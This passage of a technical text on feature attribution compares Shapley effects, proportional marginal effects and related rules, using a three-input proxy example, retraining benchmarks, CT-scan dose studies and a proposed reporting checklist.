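In the proxy example, suppose we have already deleted X2 and must choose whether to delete X1 or X3 next. Without retraining, deleting X1 loses all the remaining output variance, while deleting X3 loses none. With retraining, the new model can predict from X3 after we delete X1, so it still explains 40.5 per cent of the original variance, compared with 50 per cent if we delete X3. The gap between the two choices shrinks from 50 points to 9.5. If the correlation between X1 and X3 were near 1, the gap would almost disappear, and we could no longer use the test to tell a used feature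 from an unused one.

Katakam ran this test on two datasets, one about income and one about credit card defaults. For each attribution method, he ranked the features by their average absolute share over the training cases. He then replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent of features with their average values, retrained the network each time, and calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of features replaced. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

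| Method | Area, income data | Area, credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The fraction removed runs from 0 to 0.5, so dividing these areas by 0.5 gives average accuracies. On the income data, the average accuracies range only from 78.8 to 80.1 per cent. The order of the methods also changes between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.5. Katakam concludes that no method dominates.

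His own method came last on the income data, although it led on most scores in the artificial tasks. He explains that the method is meant for single predictions, whereas retraining tests a global ranking. He may be right, but then the artificial benchmark would have misled an analyst who wanted the global ranking.

### Whether the scores agree

If many tests favoured the same allocation, the choice of test would matter less. Sarpong and Commey report that earlier evaluations on the same benchmarks reached incompatible conclusions about which method was most faithful, meaning that its attributions best matched the model's behaviour. Saifullah and colleagues compared methods more systematically, applying 17 scores, ten of them for faithfulness, to 13 attribution methods on eight document datasets and four models.

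They found moderate to strong agreement among the method rankings from five of the faithfulness scores: two deletion scores, a test of whether the top features suffice for the prediction, and two correlations between attributions and changes in output. For the scores that delete random sets of features, the size of the set (20, 40 or 60 per cent of the features) made little difference.

Two other scores were of no use. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed or restored, and 0 otherwise. It was nearly always 0 because a tiny fluctuation is enough to fail. Infidelity, which adds noise to the inputs, gave almost identical values for 11 of the 13 methods.

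The other tests agree partly because they work the same way. They all replace features and record how the output changes, using the same replacements and the same groups of features. The attribution methods also use those replacements and groups, where they need any. Occlusion, which came out as the most faithful method overall, works like the tests but on a smaller scale, replacing a small window of the input and recording the change in the output. The result is useful to someone who wants to know what happens when parts of a document are blanked out in this way, but it gives less support to the claim that occlusion is the most faithful method in general.

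Scores for other qualities favoured other methods. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP programs, was among the best at making its shares add up to the right total and the worst at producing simple explanations. Attention rollout, which combines a model's internal attention weights, was the most stable when the inputs changed slightly, but its faithfulness varied. The overall winner therefore depends on how the analyst weights the 17 scores, of which efficiency is one.

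### What an allocation can't tell the reader

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether a reader can infer a model's behavior from attributions. They assume that the attribution method is complete (their term for efficient) and linear in the model, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. They also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

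"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the reader's question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the output or that it would not. It proves that, in the worst case, a reader who sees only the attributions can do no better than random guessing. The result applies to describing a model's behaviour near one case, finding features that the model should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

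Two models with a single feature show how this can happen. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², and suppose we explain each model's prediction at x = 1 against a baseline of 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so efficiency gives the feature a share of 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. If x is an applicant's income, a small raise would increase the score under f and lower it under g, and the applicant can't tell from the share of 1 which model the lender uses.

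The Shapley value satisfies the theorems' assumptions, and the theorems limit what a reader can infer from it. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems don't cover proportional rules, which are not linear, but the one-feature example does, because efficiency alone fixes the share in that example.

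The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't make attributions useless for every model. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the share of 1 reveals the slope, but for a neural network the reader usually has no such guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. For example, answering the applicant's question takes only one more prediction, at a slightly higher income.

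### From a task to a rule

In feature selection, a direct test can choose better inputs than either main rule. The earlier linear model has coefficients of 3 and 1 on two correlated inputs and 1 on a third, independent input. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 and we can measure only two inputs. Shapley effects and PME both rank the two correlated inputs highest, and that pair explains 94.1 per cent of the variance. The first and third inputs together explain 99.9 per cent. We can find this better pair by comparing how much variance each of the three possible pairs explains, without dividing the variance among individual inputs.

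Cho and Joseph ran a direct test of this kind on three real datasets. They predicted the outcome using only the features that PRIME selected, then again using all the features, and compared the errors. With the selected features, the typical error was 13 per cent lower for the concrete data, 19 per cent lower for the aircraft noise data and 1 per cent lower for the car fuel consumption data. These results support the selection step for this kind of prediction, but the predictions did not use the shares.

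Other tasks point to different numbers, even in the proxy example:

| Question | What to measure | X1, X2, X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to this input? | Output variance when only this input varies | 1, 1, 0 |
| How well does this input predict the output by itself? | Fraction of variance explained alone | 0.5, 0.5, 0.405 |
| What do we lose if this sensor fails and we retrain? | Fall in explained variance | 0.095, 0.5, 0 |
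| What does each sensor add if we install them in random order? | Average gain when installed | 0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025 |
| What does each add if X1 always comes before X3? | Average gain when installed | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The first three questions can be answered directly, with measurements that don't need to add up to the output variance. An auditor needs the first measurement to find out whether a lender's model reads a protected attribute, and the second to find out how closely the model's output follows that attribute. Neither measurement requires choosing between Shapley effects and PME.

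The last two questions do require dividing the total, because the gains in any one order add up to it. The task also determines which rule to use. If the engineer installs sensors in random order, the Shapley effects are the sensors' average gains, and anyone can check them by simulating the installations. If X1's sensor is always installed first, the asymmetric rule gives the right averages, and X3's Shapley effect of 0.2025 is too high.

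PME suits a task in which the engineer retires sensors and tends to start with those whose loss does the least harm. In the proxy example, X3 then always goes before X1, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). When every sensor is useful, however, the allocation depends on how often the engineer departs from that order. In the linear model with coefficients of 3 and 1, always retiring the sensor whose loss does the least harm would give the stronger of the two correlated inputs about 94 per cent of the variance. PME gives it 85 per cent because it also gives some weight to other orders. Its formula fixes how often those occur, and the engineer's maintenance records could be used to check whether that is realistic.

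## Checking how much the choice matters and reporting it

An analyst may have to report shares before anyone has settled what they are for. In that case, the analyst can still find out which conclusions depend on the allocation rule:

1. Fix the model, the quantity to divide, the list of features and the value function.
2. Compute the shares under at least two rules that treat shared credit differently.
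3. Estimate the error in the shares separately, so that noise doesn't pass for a difference between rules.
4. Write down the statements the reader will act on, such as "X3 can be dropped", and check each one under every rule.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar sequence for investigating disagreement between two methods. They first confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, then measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They treat the disagreement as substantive only if all of these match.

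In the proxy example, no feature has a larger share than X2 under either Shapley effects or PME, but Shapley effects give X3 about a fifth of the variance and PME gives it none. An analyst who had compared Shapley effects with the proportional Shapley value would have missed this difference, because the proportional Shapley value also gives X3 about a fifth. The second rule should therefore be one that could plausibly change the reader's decision.

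### A second rule from the same model runs

If the analyst has the value of every coalition, applying a second allocation rule takes little extra computation. But with many features, analysts usually sample some of the orders in which features join and average the marginal contributions. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi and colleagues show how to reuse such a sample for another rule.

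Suppose the analyst sampled orders with probabilities p(π) and wants the rule that uses probabilities p′(π). Each sampled order then gets the weight p′(π)/p(π), and the new share is the average of weight times marginal contribution. For the Shapley value, p(π) is 1/d!. For the proportional Shapley value with positive individual values,

p′(π) = Π v(π_j) / (v(π_1) + … + v(π_j)), multiplied over positions j = 2 to d,

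where π_j is the feature in position j. In the proxy example, the individual values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.405, which gives these weights:

| Order | X3 adds | Shapley probability | Proportional probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.865 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.956 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.865 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.405 | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.956 |
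| 3, 1, 2 | 0.405 | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.180 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.405 | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.180 |

The weighted average for X3 is 0.405 · (0.956 + 1.180 + 1.180)/6 = 0.224, as before. (The closed formula printed in the paper has the ratio upside down and sums over too many features. With three equally strong features it gives each order a probability of 1/9, so the six add up to only 2/3. The sampling procedure printed beside it is correct.)

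Reusing the orders also makes the comparison more precise. X3's two shares differ by 0.021. If an analyst samples 200 orders separately for each rule, the standard error of that difference is about 0.020, so the analyst could easily miss it or get its sign wrong. Reweighting one sample of 200 reduces the standard error to about 0.003, because most of the noise affects both estimates in the same way.

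Reweighted shares may not add up to the whole quantity, since the weights average exactly one only over all the orders. Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this but introduces a small bias. A more serious problem is that a few orders may carry most of the weight. Suppose one of 37 features has ten times the individual value of each of the others. By a standard approximation, 200 orders sampled for the Shapley value are then only as useful as about 43 sampled directly for the proportional rule.

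The original sample must also include every kind of order that the new rule uses. If X1 always comes before X3 in the sample, an analyst can't measure what X3 adds when it joins first. An analyst can therefore reuse Shapley orders to compute asymmetric values, but not the reverse.

The analyst can also use the same runs to compute PME. Reading each sampled order backwards gives an order of removal, and the coalition values already computed give the loss at every step. Each order's weight is one divided by the product of its cumulative losses, rescaled so that the weights average one. Small losses make these weights very uneven. In the earlier calculation, which set the loss from removing X3 to 0.01, two of the six orders have 90 per cent of the weight. If the loss is exactly zero, the weights are infinite and the analyst needs the special PME formula instead.

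### What agreement between two rules shows

Il Idrissi and colleagues used both rules to divide prediction intervals from conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out data and then makes the interval wide enough to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. The value of a coalition of features is, for example, the upper limit of the interval from a model trained on only those features.

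Their largest dataset covers engagement with 79,788 Facebook posts and has 37 features. An exact calculation would require 2^37 models, or about 137 billion, so they sampled 200 orderings of the features, which required 6,814 models. For each post in the test set, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their shares of the upper limit, then counted how often each feature took each rank.

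The overall ranking could change with the choice of rule or the choice between two models, a linear quantile regression and a quantile random forest. A new model changes the coalition values, while a new rule only divides them differently. Someone who wants to know what makes engagement with posts uncertain has to consider the variation between models, but someone explaining one deployed model can ignore it.

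Sampling error may account for some of the changes in rank. With 200 orders, the standard error of a feature's share is about 7 per cent of the standard deviation of its marginal contributions, which could be enough to swap features with similar shares.

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that agreement between the two rankings raises confidence in the results because it indicates that they are not sensitive to the allocation. Agreement is a reason to be confident that switching between these two rules makes little difference, but it doesn't support the value function, which both rules share. In the earlier model y² with the unused input x, the conditional value function treats x and y identically, so both rules give x half the credit, and their agreement could make an auditor more confident in a misleading answer.

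The two rules can also agree because of where the value function's zero is set. Suppose the upper limit is 100 comments with no features, 110 with x1 alone, 101 with x2 alone and 131 with both. The total to divide is 31, of which 20 is the joint dividend. The Shapley value gives (20, 11). If the proportional rule splits the joint dividend using the raw values 110 and 101 as weights, it gives about (20.4, 10.6), which looks like strong agreement. If it first subtracts the starting value of 100, the weights are 10 and 1, and the shares are about (28.2, 2.8). The large starting value made the raw weights nearly equal, so the proportional rule split the joint dividend almost equally, as the Shapley value does.

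Disagreement between allocation rules is often more useful than agreement, because one example is enough to show that a statement depends on the rule. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also suggest examining more than one method when a conclusion depends on importance scores. But their methods differ in more than the allocation rule, so an analyst who follows this advice still has to work out what causes any disagreement.

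### Shapley effects and PME on CT-scan doses

*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) compares two rules on a practical problem. Epidemiologists who study whether childhood CT scans cause cancer have to calculate the radiation dose to each organ from inputs that are often uncertain. The goal was to identify which of eight inputs matter most, so that researchers would know which uncertainties to model.

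The data came from 8,848 scans of children in French hospitals. Foucault and colleagues estimated both allocations for the brain and the red bone marrow, in four classes of scan. In all eight comparisons, Shapley effects and PME put the same input first. Only one comparison gave the same complete ranking. The largest conflict over the lower ranks concerned the marrow dose from scans of the abdomen and pelvis:

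| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| Tube voltage (kVp) | 41.0% | 53.9% |
| Pitch (table movement per rotation) | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Tube current times exposure time (mAs) | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| Gender | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Age | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| End of scanned region | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Start of scanned region | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Scanner model | −2.6% | 3.7% |

Tube voltage is the most important input under both rules. It explains more than half the variance only under PME, and mAs is among the three most important inputs only under Shapley effects.

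The two rules disagree about mAs because it interacts with voltage and pitch in the dose formula, and each rule divides that joint contribution differently. Unlike in the proxy example, correlation is not the cause, since Foucault and colleagues report that mAs was not correlated with any other input. They consider the PME division better, but whether it is depends on what the reader will use it for.

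Someone deciding whether mAs needs careful modelling should be wary of the 2.6 per cent figure, because the calculated dose is proportional to mAs. If mAs is independent of the other inputs, its total effect is at least as large as its Shapley effect, which is estimated at 13.8 per cent. Leaving mAs unknown would then lose at least 13.8 per cent of the explained variance, provided that the estimate is right.

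Exact Shapley effects can't be negative, so the negative share for scanner model is off by at least 2.6 percentage points. Another estimate in the study was −4.8 per cent. Foucault and colleagues attribute negative values to their nearest-neighbour method, which used 100 neighbours, a number they call arbitrary, while this class contained only 823 scans. With errors this large, differences of one or two points in the table mean little. The 11-point gap for mAs is harder to dismiss as estimation error, though the error could be larger for mAs than for scanner model.

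They also recalculated the shares on 200 random subsamples, each containing 90 per cent of the data. This measures how much the shares depend on which scans are in the data, but it can't reveal an error that the neighbour method makes every time. It is best to calculate the difference between rules within each subsample, because the errors they share then largely cancel.

The choice of rule can matter for one output of a model and hardly at all for another. Foucault and colleagues also analysed a model of the 2020 COVID-19 epidemic in France, with nine inputs whose correlations came from fitting the model to real data. For the peak number of patients in intensive care, the two rules gave similar results, with the leading input receiving 27 per cent under Shapley effects and 31 per cent under PME. For the total number of reported cases, the probability that an infected person has mild or no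 symptoms received 32 per cent under Shapley effects and 88 per cent under PME.

The date when social distancing and lockdown took effect ranked second for reported cases under Shapley effects, with 12.8 per cent, but eighth under PME, with 0.5 per cent. A summary for policymakers that called this date the second most important uncertainty would therefore depend entirely on the choice of rule.

### Bounds for every order-based rule

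Trying two rules can show that a statement is fragile, but can't show that it holds for all rules. For rules that average over orders, there is a simple bound. Every such share is an average of the feature's marginal contributions, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them:

min [v(S and j) − v(S)] ≤ s_j ≤ max [v(S and j) − v(S)], taken over all coalitions S without j.

A rule can reach either end by putting all its probability on an order in which the members of the relevant S join first and j comes next. The bound also covers rules applied to the dual game, such as PME.

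For the proxy example, the earlier table of orders gives these bounds:

- X1: 0.095 to 0.5
- X2: exactly 0.5
- X3: 0 to 0.405

X2's share is therefore at least as large as X1's under every order-based rule. X1's share exceeds X3's under Shapley effects, the proportional Shapley value and PME, but not under the asymmetric rule that puts X3 before X1. An analyst who had tried only the first three might have thought that X1 ranks above X3 under every order-based rule. In general, it does so only if the probability that X3 joins before X1 is less than about 0.62.

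Checking a statement about several features in each order is better than combining their separate bounds. X1 and X3 together add exactly 0.5 in every order, so their joint share is 0.5 under every rule, whereas adding their separate bounds gives a range of 0.095 to 0.905. X1's contribution minus X3's is 0.5 in half the orders and −0.31 in the others, so the choice of rule can reverse their ranking.

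The bounds are easy to calculate for a feature that is independent of all the others. Its smallest marginal contribution to explained variance is its first-order effect, and its largest is its total effect. In the earlier model f = X1 + X1·X2, X1's share must lie between 0.5 and 1 and X2's between 0 and 0.5. X1 therefore ranks at least as high as X2, whether or not the analyst accepts how Shapley effects or PME divide the interaction.

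When inputs are correlated, an analyst may have to search all the coalitions to find the smallest and largest contributions. Taking them from a sample of orders tends to make the bounds too narrow, because the sample may miss the extremes. Errors in the estimated coalition values can widen the bounds instead.

Rules that split dividends without using orders can give shares outside the bounds. In the example with three identical sensors, every marginal contribution is 0 or 1, but one of those rules gave a sensor a share of −1. Changing the value function can also move a share outside the bounds, as it did for the Gaussian prediction.

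### Alternatives to a single list

Reporting these ranges is the most direct way to show that the shares depend on the rule, but the ranges can be too wide to be useful. For a product of three independent inputs with mean zero, each feature's range runs from 0 to 1. These ranges accurately reflect what the coalition values establish about individual shares, but they don't help a reader who needs to rank the features.

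Information about the task can narrow the range. Suppose an engineer knows that the sensor for X1 goes in before the sensor for X3 in at least half of all installations. X1's share then lies between 0.2975 and 0.5 and X3's between 0 and 0.2025, so X1 ranks above X3.

Another option is to leave the dividends unsplit. For the proxy example, the report would list 0.5 for X1, 0.5 for X2, 0.405 for X3 and −0.405 for X1 and X3 jointly. This list loses no information and requires no allocation rule, but the reader needs an explanation of the negative term.

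The full list of dividends quickly becomes too long, but an analyst could report only those for single features and pairs and combine the rest into one remainder. For the 37 Facebook features, this would take 704 models, about a tenth as many as the 200 sampled orders required. This approach works well only if the remainder is small. With three identical sensors, the single dividends sum to 3 and the pair dividends to −3, which leaves all the variance in the remainder.

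Averaging several methods produces a short list, but makes it harder to say what the numbers mean. In the proxy example, the average of Shapley effects and PME is about (0.40, 0.5, 0.10). It is efficient, and an order-based rule could produce it. But X3's share of 0.10 doesn't show that the model ignores X3, as PME's zero does. Nor is it the average gain from installing X3's sensor when the sensors are installed in random order, as the Shapley effect is.

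Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which don't share a value function. Anchor looks for conditions on a few features that nearly guarantee the prediction. They convert each explanation into a ranking and score it on complexity, faithfulness and stability. Methods with better scores get more weight in the combined ranking.

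The combination is mainly meant to avoid being the worst on any of the three scores. The tests used random forests on five datasets, with five or ten cases explained from each. On the German credit data, with four methods ranked from 1 (best) to 4, the combination had average ranks of 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness. SHAP's average ranks were 3.4, 1.0 and 2.0. SHAP was the most stable method on every dataset, so a reader who cares mainly about stability would do better to use SHAP alone.

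The combination also failed to achieve its goal on another credit dataset, PAKDD2010, where it tied with Anchor for the worst faithfulness under one weighting method and came last under another. With so few cases, most differences in faithfulness were not statistically significant.

Its good results for complexity are less informative than they look. The complexity score uses only the sum of the inverse ranks, the spread of the ranks and the number of features. If no features tie, these are the same for every ranking, so methods can differ on this score only because of ties.

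An aggregate ranking may be useful for choosing a few features to investigate. But it doesn't divide a total among the features, so it can't replace the shares in a report that has to account for that total.

### What to state in a report

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that explain single predictions. They present it as a proposal, not an adopted standard. The items cover what is explained, how the method works and what evidence supports the result. One item is a sanity check, such as replacing the model's parameters with random values to confirm that the attributions change.

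The checklist would catch most of the hidden differences in value functions described earlier, but it doesn't require a second allocation rule. In one of its worked examples, a credit model explained with SHAP, the report gives the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio (0.71) but not whether another rule would rank the two features differently.

Three more entries would close that gap: the shares under a second rule, the range of shares across all suitable rules, and the statements that hold under all of them. The table below fills in the ten items and these three for the proxy example, adapted slightly for a division of variance.

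| What to state | Entry for the proxy example |
|---|---|
| Model and quantity | f = X1 + X2; the variance of f, which is 2 |
| Features and display | Three separate inputs; shares as fractions of the variance |
| Reference distribution | Standard Gaussians; X1 and X3 have correlation 0.9, X2 is independent |
| Value function | Fraction of variance explained by the best guess from the known features |
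| Coalitions or orders used | All eight coalitions |
| Rule and its properties | Shapley effects (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025); efficient, symmetric and additive, but without exclusion |
| Approximation error | None; the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Changing the model to X2 + X3 swaps the shares of X1 and X3 |
| Faithfulness or stability | Removing X3 leaves f unchanged despite its share; at a correlation of 0.8 the shares are (0.34, 0.5, 0.16) |
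| Known problems | X3 receives credit although the model does not use it |
| *Added:* second rule | PME (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| *Added:* range over order-based rules | X1 0.095 to 0.5; X2 0.5; X3 0 to 0.405 |
| *Added:* statements that hold throughout | X2's share is at least as large as X1's; X1 and X3 together receive 0.5 |
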